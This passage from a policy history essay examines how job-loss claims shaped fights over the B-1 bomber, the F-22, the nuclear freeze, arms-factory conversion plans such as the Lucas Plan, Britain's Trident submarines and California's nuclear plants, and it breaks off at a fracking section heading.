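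| December 1977 | House | Take back $462 million already granted | 191 | 166 | Voteview |
| 1 February 1978 | Senate | Take back the $462 million | 37 | 58 | Voteview |
| 22 February 1978 | House | Take back the $462 million | 182 | 234 | Voteview |
| July 1983 | Senate | Remove money for the revived B-1 | 68 | 30 | Voteview |

Congress also insisted on a flight-test programme that kept four prototypes flying, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Send-Off for Last B-1 Bomber*. By 1980 the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, Iran was holding American hostages, and Congress had voted money for a new long-range combat aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Tale of Two Bombers* (2006) says the cancelled B-1 had by then become a symbol of Carter's weakness. Ronald Reagan promised to build it, and in October 1981 he ordered 100 of an improved version, along with 132 stealth bombers. The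 Air Force argued that the B-1 was the quickest way to show the Soviet Union that the United States was rearming. The plane easily survived the Senate vote of 1983, at the height of the nuclear freeze campaign.

Jobs helped to sustain support for the B-1 in Congress, but they do not explain its revival very well, since the jobs at stake had been much the same when Carter cancelled it in 1977. Rockwell later failed to sell more B-1s even though far more people were building them than in 1977, which is further evidence that jobs were not decisive. In 1986, with layoffs approaching, the company offered the Air Force 48 more bombers at $195 million each, compared with $275 million each for the first 100, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). The idea had some support in Congress, but the Pentagon wanted to move on to the stealth bomber.

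The programme employed 55,000 people across the country at its peak, according to the Los Angeles Times' *B-1 Legacy* (1993). The last plane left the factory in 1988, and five years later only about 1,500 people still worked on maintaining or updating the fleet. The revival therefore provided several years of well-paid work but not permanent jobs. It also delayed the layoffs until a worse time for many of the workers, when the Cold War was ending and other defence companies were cutting staff too.

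### The F-22 fighter and the claim of 95,000 jobs

In 2009 Robert Gates, the defence secretary, recommended ending production of the F-22 fighter with the 187 aircraft already built or on order. The Senate Armed Services Committee added $1.75 billion for seven more. President Obama threatened to veto the bill if the money stayed in (Baker, 2009, *Obama praises Senate vote on F-22 funding*).

In *Machinists Vow to Continue Fight for F-22 Funding* (2009), the Machinists' union (IAM) said that ending the programme would put more than 95,000 jobs in 44 states at risk. In letters to senators, the unions counted 25,000 direct jobs and 70,000 indirect ones. That implies a multiplier of 3.8 total jobs per direct job, twice the long-run figure that Bartik and Sotherland measured for a whole state. The 95,000 figure also made no allowance for other work that the same plants and people might take on.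 The jobs would not have ended with the vote, since the companies still had aircraft to finish.

Supporters also warned about the loss of skills. According to the Congressional Record, a Connecticut senator told colleagues that the state could lose about 2,000 jobs, but that possibly losing the ability to make advanced jet engines mattered more. This argument was more relevant to a defence debate and did not depend on a multiplier. Its weakness was that the engine maker, Pratt & Whitney, had other military engines to build.

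The job claims were easier to resist because the military leadership opposed buying more F-22s. The Pentagon's spokesman said that more of the planes would take money from things the forces needed, including 22,000 extra soldiers for the Army, according to WBUR (2009). The saving therefore had an identifiable use, and people inside the Pentagon would fight for it. Saxby Chambliss, a senator from Georgia, where Lockheed Martin assembled the plane, said, "I've never seen the White House lobby like they've lobbied on this issue."

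Local interests cut across party lines. The president's opponents included powerful Democratic committee chairmen, according to The Washington Times (2009). Carl Levin, a Democrat, and John McCain, a Republican, sponsored the amendment to remove the money. Levin's state, Michigan, had lost many jobs in the car industry, according to the Los Angeles Times (2009), so he had reason to be concerned about unemployment. The Senate passed the amendment by 58 votes to 40.

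The House had approved money for more F-22s, as Air & Space Forces Magazine noted at the time, but the final law contained none, and production ended at 187. Lockheed Martin was already preparing to make a newer fighter, the F-35, in much larger numbers. Its parts came from more than 90 congressional districts, according to Opalo. Many legislators whose districts lost work on the F-22 could therefore expect work on the F-35.

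### Do local contracts or beliefs decide votes?

Political scientists have tried to test the mechanism with many roll-call votes on weapons. They compare two possible explanations for how members vote: the military money that goes to each member's district or state, and the member's ideology, usually measured from votes on other subjects. If contracts matter, members with more of them should support weapons more often than equally conservative or liberal colleagues with fewer.

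Most of this research has found that ideology predicts votes much better. James Lindsay and Kenneth Mayer, who both published books on the politics of weapons buying in 1991, came to that view. In *Congress and Nuclear Weapons* (1991), Lindsay also studied four programmes, including the Trident submarine and the MX missile, and disputed the common belief that Congress harms the national interest when it intervenes in defence.

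Voters' opinions on defence also matter, whether or not those voters build weapons. Bartels (1991), in *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, examined votes on the military build-up in Reagan's first year and estimated that public demand for more defence spending added almost $17 billion to the 1982 budget. This fits the history of the B-1, which was revived when public opinion changed.

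Rebecca Thorpe, a political scientist at the University of Washington, thinks earlier researchers measured the wrong thing, because a $50 million contract matters little in Los Angeles but may support much of a small town. She therefore looked at how far each district relied on military work, and found that districts with less varied economies relied on it most. Their representatives supported military spending most consistently, according to the University of Washington's *Rebecca Thorpe studies military spending in new book The American Warfare State* (2014). *Appendix 5.2. House Roll-Call Votes* lists the votes she analysed, which include general defence cuts and fights over particular weapons, such as a 1993 attempt to take $1.5 billion from missile defence. The House rejected that cut by 272 to 160.

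Thorpe's measure reflects the mechanism better than total dollars do, because it captures whether a district has other sources of work. But dependence and ideology are hard to separate. *How the American military economy promotes bipartisan support for large defense budgets* (Thorpe, 2016) points out that the regions which gained most from military investment since the Second World War now mostly vote Republican. Roll-call votes alone can't show whether these conservative districts would support weapons without the contracts, or whether decades of military work made them more favourable to defence. If the second explanation is right, a study that adjusts for ideology would hide part of the economic effect.

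Studies of votes may also miss the effect of jobs where it is strongest. If a contractor has placed work in 48 states, nearly every senator's state has some of it, which leaves few senators without contracts for comparison. These studies also leave out the programmes that presidents never try to cancel because they expect to lose. The number of jobs at stake in each state is often small as well. Spread evenly, the F-22's 95,000 jobs would have come to about 2,200 per state, which is hardly enough to turn a firm opponent into a supporter. By contrast, a military base's jobs are all in one place, and Congress had so much trouble closing bases that it eventually handed the choice to an independent commission.

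On balance, ideology predicts how members of Congress vote on weapons better than local contracts do. Contracts are most useful for explaining exceptions, such as the Democrats who defended the F-22 against a Democratic president. These exceptions can decide close votes. In September 1977 the House dropped the B-1's production money by three votes, so two members switching sides to protect a local factory would have reversed the result.

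### Why two cancellations lasted and one did not

The SST, the B-1 and the F-22 all had large contractors, union support and alarming job-loss figures, so differences in the job claims cannot explain why only the B-1 was revived. The buyer's attitude explains more. After the Senate vote in 1971, federal officials looked for private money to finish the SST and found no bank willing to negotiate. The government had been the only serious source of funds, and once it withdrew, Boeing's head of the programme told reporters that the company was out of the project. The Bush administration had already tried to stop F-22 production at 183 aircraft, as Levin reminded the Senate, according to the Congressional Record. Because two presidents of different parties had reached nearly the same conclusion, a change of government was unlikely to bring the plane back.

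The Air Force accepted the loss of the B-1 but still expected to need a new bomber. Carter's substitute, a missile carried by an already old aircraft, left that demand in place for a later president with more money to spend. The F-35 gave the Air Force and Lockheed Martin another programme to turn to, whereas the cruise missile did not give Rockwell one.

According to Responsible Statecraft, Congress also provided more than $400 million for further research and development on the B-1, so in 1981 Reagan could revive the programme by ordering a design that had already flown for years. Campaigners who want to end a programme permanently have good reason to oppose such funding. It is attractive to those who want only a pause, because a small test programme can keep the most specialised skills alive without paying for full production. It does little for assembly workers, who still lose their jobs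 during the pause.

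## Nuclear disarmament campaigns and plans to convert arms factories

The groups that opposed the B-1 could promise money for hospitals, but they had little to offer the machinists building the plane. Campaigners for nuclear disarmament had the same problem on a larger scale, because they wanted to stop a whole class of weapons. Some proposed economic conversion, which means moving a military plant, its workforce and its skills to civilian production. Several union leaders liked the idea, but very few arms factories tried it.

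### What the nuclear freeze offered workers

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, published a "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Under this freeze, according to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, factories would have stopped making warheads, nuclear missiles, new bombers meant mainly for nuclear use, and plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. Crews could still have maintained existing weapons, and shipyards could have replaced old submarines one for one.

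Forsberg also estimated that a freeze would save the United States about $100 billion over the 1980s, which the government could use to cut taxes, restore public services or pay for renewable energy. She expected the government to help nuclear plants convert to civilian work, but her four-page proposal had little room to explain how.

Local campaigners took up the point about savings. In Memphis, peace activists allied with public-housing tenants and a medical workers' union in April 1982. Their version of the freeze petition called for the money saved to go to "human-needs programs", according to Southern Exposure, a magazine about the American South. Some activists worried that this would put off people who favoured both disarmament and cuts in social spending, but the petitioners had not yet met this objection.

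That November, New Jersey's ballot question asked voters to support a mutual freeze and to "apply the money saved to human needs and tax reduction". Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, which reprints the text, says the question passed overwhelmingly in every county. The wording could attract both people who wanted more public spending and people who wanted less. Michigan's question asked Congress to move the money to civilian use, while the California text quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) asked only for a freeze. All three passed, so the promise of savings probably did not decide the results.

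The wording of the nuclear freeze proposals offered nothing to the people who made the weapons. Ed Glennon, who edited a newsletter on converting arms factories for the peace group SANE, estimated that a freeze in 1983 might put more than 300,000 jobs at risk. He thought that the economy would gain in the long run, but that only early planning for jobs and incomes could prevent hardship. Southern Exposure reported that very few freeze groups were doing such planning and called the campaigns "noticeably weak on economics". At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a group that wanted to convert the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant had not convinced the workers that other jobs would be available.

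Three hundred thousand jobs were only about 0.3% of American employment. But national unemployment rose above 10% in late 1982, and many of these jobs were in places like Oak Ridge, where one government plant employed much of the town. Workers there had good reason to ask for more than a long-run forecast.

### Which unions joined, and why

The freeze nevertheless won more union support than disarmament campaigns usually did. Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* lists 25 national unions and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, as supporters. *The American Peace Movements*, from culture-of-peace.info, counts 20 unions and says they probably represented a larger share of organised labour than had ever taken a peace position before. It adds that the campaign's leaders were still mostly white and middle class.

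Some of these unions had little to lose from a freeze. AFSCME, the union of state and local government employees, complained in its 1984 resolution *Nuclear Weapons Freeze* that cuts to the domestic programmes its members worked in were paying for the arms build-up. The union also said that weapons created fewer jobs per dollar than any other government spending, and it wanted the savings from arms control spent on creating jobs and meeting human needs. The American Federation of Teachers supported a freeze on security grounds in its resolution *Nuclear Freeze*, which condemned the Soviet build-up as well as the Reagan administration's talk of limited nuclear war.

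The AFL-CIO's support for the nuclear freeze was a smaller sacrifice than it might seem, because a union could oppose the arms race between the superpowers without opposing any particular order at a member's factory. Hundreds of thousands of members of its unions had jobs that depended on military spending, and its construction and industrial unions had generally been hawkish, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Breaking with the past, AFL-CIO says 'maybe' to military freeze*. The federation endorsed the freeze in 1983 but went on supporting a larger military budget. Its council did not urge Congress to freeze that budget until February 1985, and then only if Congress also cut or froze social programmes.

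The Machinists and the United Auto Workers were the two biggest unions in the arms plants. The Machinists came out for conversion in the late 1970s, and the United Auto Workers was sympathetic, although it had recently lobbied for the B-1 bomber. These positions were consistent, because a union that wants new work in place before the old work ends will defend the old work until then.

But many members were not persuaded. When a former missile designer discussed conversion with Ken Banda, who led the Machinists at Lockheed in California, Banda replied that the members earned the highest wages in the Santa Clara Valley and asked, "Why should we care about conversion?" Harry Adams, an active union member at Westinghouse who opposed military spending, told FoundSF's *Fighting the War at Home* (1983) that he never heard about the meetings between union leaders and the local conversion project.

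### How much jobs mattered to the freeze

The nuclear freeze was more popular with the public than with Congress. Wittner reports that five polls in 1983 found, on average, 72% in favor and 20% opposed. In 1982 campaigners won nine of the ten statewide votes. The House rejected a freeze resolution by 204 to 202 in August 1982 and passed a heavily amended one by 278 to 149 the following May. In October 1983 the Senate set the proposal aside by 58 to 40.

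The recorded arguments against the freeze were mostly about security. President Reagan said that the Soviet Union was ahead and that a freeze would preserve its lead. Some supporters of arms control thought a freeze would take years to negotiate and distract from a treaty already signed. The Heritage Foundation attacked six assumptions behind the freeze, none of which concerned employment. *A Force to be Reckoned With*, Maar's study of the administration's internal papers, gives two main reasons for the campaign's decline: politicians adopted the campaign's language while weakening its resolutions, and in 1983 Reagan offered a rival hope, a space-based defence against missiles.

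Jobs do appear in those papers, though not as an argument against the freeze. In April 1982, a White House official warned that the freeze was likely to crowd out "virtually everything other than jobs" in public debate.

This evidence suggests that fear of job losses played a small part in the defeat of the freeze resolutions. But the resolutions were a weak test of that fear, because they only expressed an opinion and would not have closed any plants. In December 1983 the campaign began asking Congress to withhold money for testing warheads and for testing and deploying new missiles, provided that the Soviet Union stopped too. Some members had voted for both the freeze and the MX missile, and they could no longer do so, according to the National Academies history. Support in Congress shrank, and local defense contracts may have influenced some of these members, though others doubted that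 the freeze was wise.

In July 1983, only 30 senators voted to remove money for the B-1 bomber, which a nuclear freeze would have stopped. That October, 40 senators opposed setting the freeze proposal aside. Several senators must therefore have been willing to keep the proposal under consideration while funding the bomber. Their reasons could have been military, economic or both.

Wittner argues that the movement later succeeded by pushing Reagan towards negotiation and influencing the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. By the early 1990s the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing and deploying new nuclear weapons. If Wittner is right, the campaign got much of what it wanted without solving the problem of arms workers' jobs. Those workers faced the cuts without the planning that Glennon had recommended.

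### Melman's case for conversion

The best-known advocate of conversion was Seymour Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University. He thought military spending was weakening American industry by taking capital and skilled people away from civilian firms. In a 1990 paper from the archive Economic Reconstruction, he also argued that the way military contractors were managed had made American manufacturing less competent.

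Charlie Williams, a Machinists union official, explained in a 1981 speech printed in Southern Exposure that most military contractors recovered their costs and were paid a percentage of those costs as profit. A contractor that cut its costs would therefore also cut its profit. Lloyd Dumas, a colleague of Melman's at Columbia, said that engineers designing warheads and guidance systems only occasionally discovered something useful to civilian firms. Manufacturers with stagnant productivity then had to raise prices and lost customers to foreign rivals.

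The argument that military spending held back American civilian industry was plausible but hard to prove. West Germany and Japan were catching up with American industry for other reasons, including recovery from the war. Military orders had also paid for much of the early work on jet engines, computers and microchips, which later supported large civilian industries. Even if less military spending would have made the country richer, that did not help a Lockheed machinist who needed a job the following month.

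Melman's argument about planning was more useful to that machinist. Another paper in the Economic Reconstruction archive says that workers fear losing military jobs more when there is no conversion plan, because they have no reason to believe they could make a living another way. Conversion planning therefore has to begin before a cancellation, while the plant still has orders and workers.

Supporters of conversion also produced implausibly high job figures. Williams said that the MX missile would cost $100 billion over ten years and that spending the same money on railways, solar energy and other projects would create 18.3 million jobs, more than twice the number of unemployed Americans at the time. The $100 billion would have provided less than $5,500 per job. A full-time job at the federal minimum wage paid nearly $7,000 a year, so the money would not have covered one year of wages, let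 alone materials. The estimate makes sense only if other investors supplied most of the money.

Williams's claim that military orders did not guarantee jobs was better supported. The Machinists' membership at McDonnell-Douglas in St. Louis fell from 24,000 in 1970 to around 11,000 in 1981, although the company's main military contracts doubled in value between 1975 and 1978. Inflation accounts for some of that increase, and the company also built airliners. Still, a worker there could reasonably doubt that a bigger Pentagon budget would protect the plant.

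### The bill to plan for other work

Senators George McGovern and Charles Mathias introduced the Defense Economic Adjustment Act in November 1977, and Representative Theodore Weiss introduced it in the House two months later. Its three parts, which Dumas described in the Clinton St. Quarterly (1979), dealt with finding customers, planning inside each plant and supporting workers during the conversion.

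A national council of cabinet members, union representatives and people from non-military businesses would encourage public authorities to prepare civilian projects. The council could then show a list of possible government customers to any plant that wanted to convert. It would also publish a conversion handbook.

Under the bill, every military base, factory or laboratory of any size would have needed an "alternative use" committee to receive defence contracts. Management, workers and the surrounding community would each have held a third of the seats. The committee would have had its own funding and a right to the information it needed. This was the most radical part of the bill, since it would have let outsiders see the company's equipment and plans. But the committee could only have drawn up a plan, and Dumas mentions no power to make a company carry it out.

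Finally, contractors would pay 1.25% of their gross revenue from each defence contract into a trust fund. A worker displaced by conversion could receive up to 90% of the first $20,000 of annual income and half of the next $5,000, for up to two years. The fund would also maintain benefits such as pensions for two years, and help with retraining and moving house.

These terms were generous, and the fund could have met them only if most contractors stayed in business. A company with $100 million a year in military sales would have contributed $1.25 million a year. If it closed and displaced 1,000 workers who had each earned $20,000 a year, their income support could have cost $36 million, or almost 29 years of its contributions. Other contractors' payments could have covered one such closure, but a nuclear freeze would have caused many at once while reducing the revenue that supported the fund.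 If all of Glennon's 300,000 workers had earned $20,000 a year and claimed for two years, their support would have cost almost $11 billion.

Dumas admitted in 1979 that the bill was some way from passing. Weiss kept reintroducing it, but Congress never enacted it. Many of the companies it would have regulated did not want to share their planning with a committee, and military budgets were rising, so few legislators saw an urgent need for the bill.

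### The Lucas Plan

The most detailed conversion plan came from workers at Lucas Aerospace, a British manufacturer of aircraft systems and equipment, much of it for military use. In 1974, the workforce expected layoffs. Shop stewards, the representatives union members elect in their workplaces, had formed a committee covering 13 unions at 17 sites. According to the Clinton St. Quarterly, the committee sent questionnaires asking what skills and machines each site had and what else its workers could make.

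The stewards spent 18 months collecting and analysing the answers, and in early 1976 they published a plan for about 150 products. Each had to be socially useful, and many also looked profitable. The proposals included heat pumps, kidney machines, a hybrid petrol-electric engine and a vehicle that could run on roads and railway tracks. Because the stewards worked in the factories, they knew which products would suit the existing equipment. This answered a common complaint that peace campaigners did not know what else an arms factory could make.

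Lucas's management at first refused to meet the committee, saying it was not a recognised union body. The objection was partly procedural, but the plan also challenged the company's right to choose its own products. The company could reject the plan without the stewards' consent, and the stewards had no money to make the products themselves.

In March 1978 Lucas announced that it would close several factories and lay off about 2,000 people over two years. Members of Parliament intervened, and that June management agreed to meet representatives of the stewards through an official confederation of unions. The unions said afterwards that the company had promised to delay the closures and help develop new products for two of the threatened plants. Management said the closures would go ahead regardless of the plans.

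The stewards had won some time and a hearing, but Lucas never adopted the plan. In 1981 Lucas dismissed Mike Cooley, a designer who had helped lead the committee. Cooley then worked for an enterprise board set up by the Greater London Council, which opened workshops where local people could develop products with help from engineers. Campaigners also built a working prototype of the road-rail vehicle.

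Heat pumps and hybrid engines later became big businesses for other companies. The stewards had good technical judgement, but Lucas might not have been able to sell such products at a profit in the 1970s, when oil was cheaper than it later became and the technology was less developed. With a willing employer or a government order, the plan might have been tested fairly.

### Britain's Trident submarines

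The argument about nuclear weapons and jobs has lasted longest in Britain. The country's four submarines armed with Trident nuclear missiles operate from Faslane, on the west coast of Scotland. BAE Systems is building four replacements, the Dreadnought class, at Barrow-in-Furness, an English shipbuilding town with few other large employers.

In Scotland, opponents and supporters of the Trident nuclear weapons system have cited different job figures. The Ministry of Defence told the Scottish branch of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) in 2012 that 520 civilian jobs at the Faslane naval base and the nearby weapons depot depended directly on Trident. CND and the Scottish Trades Union Congress, which jointly proposed an agency to help military plants diversify, could use that figure to argue that the losses would be manageable. Supporters of Trident instead cited all of the roughly 6,700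 people who worked at the base, and said the number would pass 8,000 as more submarines moved there.

The smaller count left out sailors and anyone whose work was only partly for Trident. The larger count included the crews and support staff of submarines that carried no nuclear weapons and could have stayed. The number of jobs lost by removing Trident would probably fall between the two, and would depend on whether the navy kept the base open for its other vessels.

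The government has said that the Dreadnought programme supports about 30,000 jobs nationally, including those at suppliers. CND has replied that spending the full cost of replacing and operating Trident, which it put at £205 billion in 2016, on other work would employ more people. Peltier makes the same comparison for the United States. Both comparisons are weak because a future government might not spend the savings at all, and in the British case might not spend them in Barrow.

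The GMB, which represents many shipyard workers, has firmly supported the new submarines. Unite, another large union in the industry, opposed nuclear weapons in principle, but its 2016 conference voted to support renewal as long as its members had no secure alternative jobs. This position was close to that of the American Machinists in the 1970s, and disarmament campaigners could in theory meet its condition.

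Jeremy Corbyn, a longtime opponent of nuclear weapons who became Labour leader in 2015, tried to answer the objection about jobs. He proposed an agency that would find new work for military plants before a cancellation. In January 2016 he also suggested that Britain could build the submarines and send them to sea without nuclear warheads, but this did not satisfy the GMB union. The plan might have saved the jobs at Barrow, but it would have kept most of the cost and removed the submarines' main purpose.

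Parliament approved the submarines in July 2016 by 472 votes to 117. Among Labour MPs, 140 voted for renewal and 47, including Corbyn, voted against. The party's 2017 manifesto supported Trident although Corbyn was still leader. Jobs gave the unions a strong reason to resist him, but many Labour MPs also thought Britain needed the weapons, and others feared voters would punish the party for giving them up. The union movement as a whole did not reject conversion, and in 2017 the Trades Union Congress, the national federation, called on Labour to begin work on a diversification agency.

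Labour returned to power in 2024 with a promise to build all four submarines. In 2025 the government held a keel-laying ceremony for the first one at Barrow and announced £15 billion for nuclear warheads. But that September, delegates at the Trades Union Congress dropped its earlier support for higher military spending, despite opposition from the GMB. The first new submarine is not due in service until the early 2030s, so in 2026 Barrow still had years of work ahead.

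Barrow's shipyard shed more than half of its workforce in the 1990s as the current submarines neared completion, and local proposals for other marine work did not replace the jobs. BAE then had trouble building the next class of attack submarines, partly because experienced designers and tradespeople had left. Supporters of Trident cite this as proof that a country cannot safely stop building submarines for a decade. It also supports Melman's point, since neither the company nor the government had found enough other work to keep those people.

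### Why few factories converted

The conversion movement rarely had buyers for the civilian products it proposed. When a company makes arms, the government pays for much of the development and agrees to buy the result. To sell a kidney machine, the same company would have to compete with firms that already knew the hospitals and how to keep prices down. The American bill listed public projects to address this, but legislators would still have had to vote the money for them. Adams, the Westinghouse worker, pointed out that his employer had moved from consumer products into military work because the profits were higher.

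The workers' skills were less of an obstacle to conversion than the companies' habits. A machinist or welder can work on a train as well as on a missile. But an arms company's engineers are used to pursuing the highest possible performance at almost any cost, and its sales staff are used to dealing with a defence ministry, which prepares the company poorly for making cheap buses. Few civilian jobs use the knowledge of the most specialised staff, such as warhead designers, and governments have sometimes given weapons laboratories new missions instead.

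A site is easier to convert than a company. Dumas cited a Pentagon report on 22 closed military bases where new uses had brought a net gain of almost 27,000 jobs, although the process took years. A closed base leaves land, buildings and perhaps a runway that employers with their own customers can use. Those employers may not hire the people who lost their jobs when the base closed.

The end of the Cold War gave conversion its best chance in the United States, because defense cuts were coming anyway. Congress voted $200 million for conversion in 1990 and $1 billion in 1992. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Converting Cold War Economy* (1992), the money moved slowly through a reluctant Defense Department and had only just begun to reach businesses and workers.

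Later spending did little for the arms workers. Foreign Policy in Focus' *Key Problems* reports that the government saved $81 billion on defence between 1993 and 1997 and used 80% of it to reduce the federal deficit. About $16.5 billion went to programmes loosely described as conversion, but nearly $7 billion of that paid for defence technology, of which only 12% had any real conversion benefit. Workers and communities received nearly $1.4 billion, less than 2% of the savings. Freeze campaigners had promised to spend such savings on human needs, and the New Jersey ballot question had not mentioned deficit reduction.

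Some people on the left had expected conversion to disappoint. In *Conversion*, Athanasiou (1981) complained that campaigners were making plans with union officials while most workers had no part in them. He predicted that the plans would probably lead to large subsidies for struggling corporations. He also thought the movement complained about the cost of weapons and promised to make American firms more competitive instead of arguing against the foreign policy that the weapons served. In his view, workers who had heard only about jobs would still support a new missile if they believed that the Soviet Union threatened them.

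Athanasiou was right that the economic case could not replace the political one. The B-1 came back when public opinion on defence changed, although the case for spending the money elsewhere was as good as before. But campaigners who ignored jobs would have had even less to say to workers at Lockheed or Barrow, and Athanasiou offered no plan of his own for those workers' wages.

Inkstick's *Converting the American War Economy* reports renewed interest in conversion in communities that oppose new military technology projects. The 2025 successor to Forsberg's appeal, the Arms Control Association's *Call to Halt and Reverse the Nuclear Arms Race*, also asks governments to redirect the savings to human needs. Organisers would now find it harder to recruit workers' representatives to plan with, because the unionised share of the workforce at the five largest American arms contractors ranges from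 only 4% at Northrop Grumman to 32% at Boeing, according to Jewish Currents' *The Problem of the Unionized War Machine*. At a company like Northrop Grumman, a committee that gave labour's seats to union officials would leave almost all employees unrepresented.

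## Campaigns against nuclear power, fracking and asbestos

Most weapons factories depend on government purchases, but power stations, gas wells and mines do not. To stop them, campaigners have had to win a ban, a refusal of permits or a deal with the owner. In every case described here, the campaigners' opponents warned of job losses, but the results differed widely.

### California's 1976 vote on nuclear power

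In June 1976 Californians voted on Proposition 15, which set two conditions for nuclear power plants. The first was that accident victims could claim full compensation, which federal law then capped at a total of $560 million. The second was that two-thirds of the state legislature found that the safety systems worked and that the waste could be stored safely. If the cap stayed, existing plants would have to cut their output to 60% of capacity after one year and, starting after five years, by a further 10% a year. Supporters called the measure a safety law, but opponents said it would shut the plants down. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Fallout from the California Nuclear Initiative* (1976) calculated that the measure could have ended nuclear power in the state by June 1987.

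The main opposition committee, Citizens for Jobs and Energy, argued that building more plants would help a weak economy and that closing the existing ones would raise electricity bills. Utilities and reactor manufacturers had a $7 million fund, against about $1 million for the other side, according to the Environmental Law Reporter. They could spend it freely because the California Supreme Court had just struck down limits on campaign spending.

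Most of organised labour opposed Proposition 15, and the building trades, which expected to build the plants, were the nuclear industry's firmest allies. *Labor's disenchantment with nuclear power* reports that dozens of construction union leaders across the country joined similar "Committees for Jobs and Energy". The electrical workers' union, the IBEW, was divided. The president of its Local 1969 signed the official ballot argument for the measure, alongside the president of the Sierra Club, an environmental group.

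Another branch, Local 1245, represented workers at Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which was finishing two reactors at Diablo Canyon on the central coast. Its newspaper gave members ten reasons to vote no in the same issue as *Energy Commissioner Cites Prop. 15 flaws* (1976). The reasons included power shortages, higher electricity prices and more than $2 billion of wasted investment, but none was about jobs. The branch also invited members to a public forum with speakers from both sides.

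Voters rejected Proposition 15 by 67.5% to 32.5%, according to the official record, *Nuclear Power Plants*. The job warnings may have contributed, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. PG&E concluded in its own analysis, *California's Proposition 15*, that voters found the measure too drastic. The company said the winning campaign had stressed higher costs, job losses and worse alternatives, but it did not separate their effects. Hensler and Hensler (1979) surveyed more than 1,000 adults for *Evaluating nuclear power* and found that opposition to nuclear power came mainly from beliefs about its risks, especially the risk that waste would harm future generations. *Voter attitudes on the 1976 California nuclear initiative* linked opposition to the measure in Sacramento County with conservative politics.

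Six days before the vote on Proposition 15, the California legislature passed three milder laws. They stopped new nuclear plants until the state was satisfied about fuel reprocessing and waste disposal, but exempted plants already running or largely built. The Environmental Law Reporter suggested that these laws may have persuaded undecided voters that the proposition was premature. The US Supreme Court upheld the waste condition in 1983, and no company has started building a commercial reactor in California since the laws passed.

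California accepted a moratorium on future plants in the same week that it refused to put existing ones at risk. The future plants would have employed thousands of construction workers, and their unions objected, but no one yet had a job at those plants to lose. The moratorium was also easier to accept because it didn't affect current electricity supplies, and rising construction costs were already making utilities wary of new reactors.

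### The Diablo Canyon settlement and its reversal

Brown and Nelson (2023) explain in *Working sunset to sunrise*, a study of Californian unions, that by 2016 PG&E had commercial reasons to give up the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, which opened in 1985. The lease for the plant's cooling system was about to expire, and the state was unlikely to renew it without changes that could cost billions of dollars. PG&E expected to lose 30% of its customers to local electricity retailers. The reactors also could not adjust quickly to changes in solar and wind output.

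Local 1245 had been lobbying to keep Diablo Canyon open. In *Update on Diablo Canyon from Tom Dalzell*, the union's business manager, Dalzell (2016), told members that the plant might close as early as 2018 if the state refused the lease. Another Californian plant, San Onofre, had already shut abruptly, and one of Local 1245's leaders told Brown and Nelson that workers there "just got wiped out". The union therefore joined PG&E and several environmental groups in a plan to run Diablo Canyon until its federal licences expired in 2024 and 2025.

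Under this plan, employees who stayed would receive an extra 25% of their pay each year, followed by severance. Younger workers could move into dismantling the plant, work that PG&E would normally have given to cheaper contractors. The union won these terms because PG&E could not run the plant safely until its last day without federally certified staff, who could easily find jobs at other reactors. PG&E also wanted the union's political support for the lease.

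PG&E first offered San Luis Obispo County nearly $50 million to offset falling property taxes, according to Power Magazine, and later raised this to $85 million for local communities. Electricity customers would pay for the whole package through their bills, so state regulators had to approve it. In January 2018 the California Public Utilities Commission allowed $211.3 million for retaining staff and $11.3 million for retraining, but refused the community payment because the legislature had not authorised one (CPUC 2018). PG&E had asked for $350 million to retain staff, and the retention bonus fell from 25% of pay to 15%, according to IBEW 1245's *CPUC Revised Proposed Decision on the PG&E Joint Proposal* (2018). NRDC, one of the environmental groups in the deal, calculated in *Diablo Canyon Closure Decision Missing Critical Elements* that the regulators had cut $226 million from a package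 of $448 million.

The California Legislature restored the retention programme and the community settlement later that year, reasoning that the plant could not run safely to its closing date without its trained workforce. The workers and the county got what PG&E had promised, but only after two years of hearings and a special law. Few employers could make a similar promise, because few can pass the cost on to millions of customers who have little choice of supplier.

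In 2022 the state reversed the plan to close Diablo Canyon. A heat wave had caused power cuts two years earlier, and PG&E was behind in buying renewable electricity to replace the plant. Lawmakers voted during another heat emergency, as the state tried to avoid blackouts, according to PBS SoCal's *Lawmakers Extend Operations for California's Last Nuclear Power Plant, Diablo Canyon*. Their law let the reactors run for up to five more years and authorised a $1.4 billion loan to PG&E, according to CARB's *Senate Bill 846 (Dodd, Bill), Diablo Canyon Powerplant* (2022).

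More than 100 representatives of IBEW Local 1245 went to the Capitol on the day of the vote. The union's *We Are All Diablo Canyon* (2022) quotes one who wanted to save 1,100 jobs, 400 of them held by union members, and the $1.1 billion the plant brought to two counties. The union reported that the measures passed 67 to 3 in the Assembly and 30 to 1 in the Senate.

Jobs don't explain this reversal well, since they were also at stake in 2016, when the union accepted the closure. The differences this time were the electricity supply and an offer of federal money for struggling reactors. Even the union's vice president, a former Diablo Canyon worker, called the risk to the grid the "number one reason" to keep the plant open. The retention bonuses were meant to keep trained staff until an orderly closure, but they probably also made it easier to keep the plant running, which the environmental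 groups had not intended.

The alliance behind the settlement soon broke up. Brown and Nelson point out that the union and the environmentalists had negotiated separately with PG&E and had never agreed about the plant's future. The union supported closure only while it seemed inevitable. In 2023 Friends of the Earth, which had helped to start the 2016 talks, sued PG&E over the reversal and named Local 1245 as a defendant.

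In April 2026, federal regulators renewed the licences of California's Diablo Canyon reactors until 2044 and 2045, but state law still requires the plant to close by 2030 unless the legislature acts (Power Magazine, *NRC Extends Operating License for California's Diablo Canyon Nuclear Plant*). Nearly 50 groups now want the later closing dates, including unions, chambers of commerce and the county's governing board. The Los Angeles Times' *California planned a nuclear exit. Now it's reconsidering* (2026) attributes much of the pressure to growing electricity demand from data centers, electric vehicles and buildings. Opponents object to the nuclear waste and the earthquake risk, and some energy researchers say the plant's inflexible output crowds out solar power.

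### Fracking in New York and Pennsylvania

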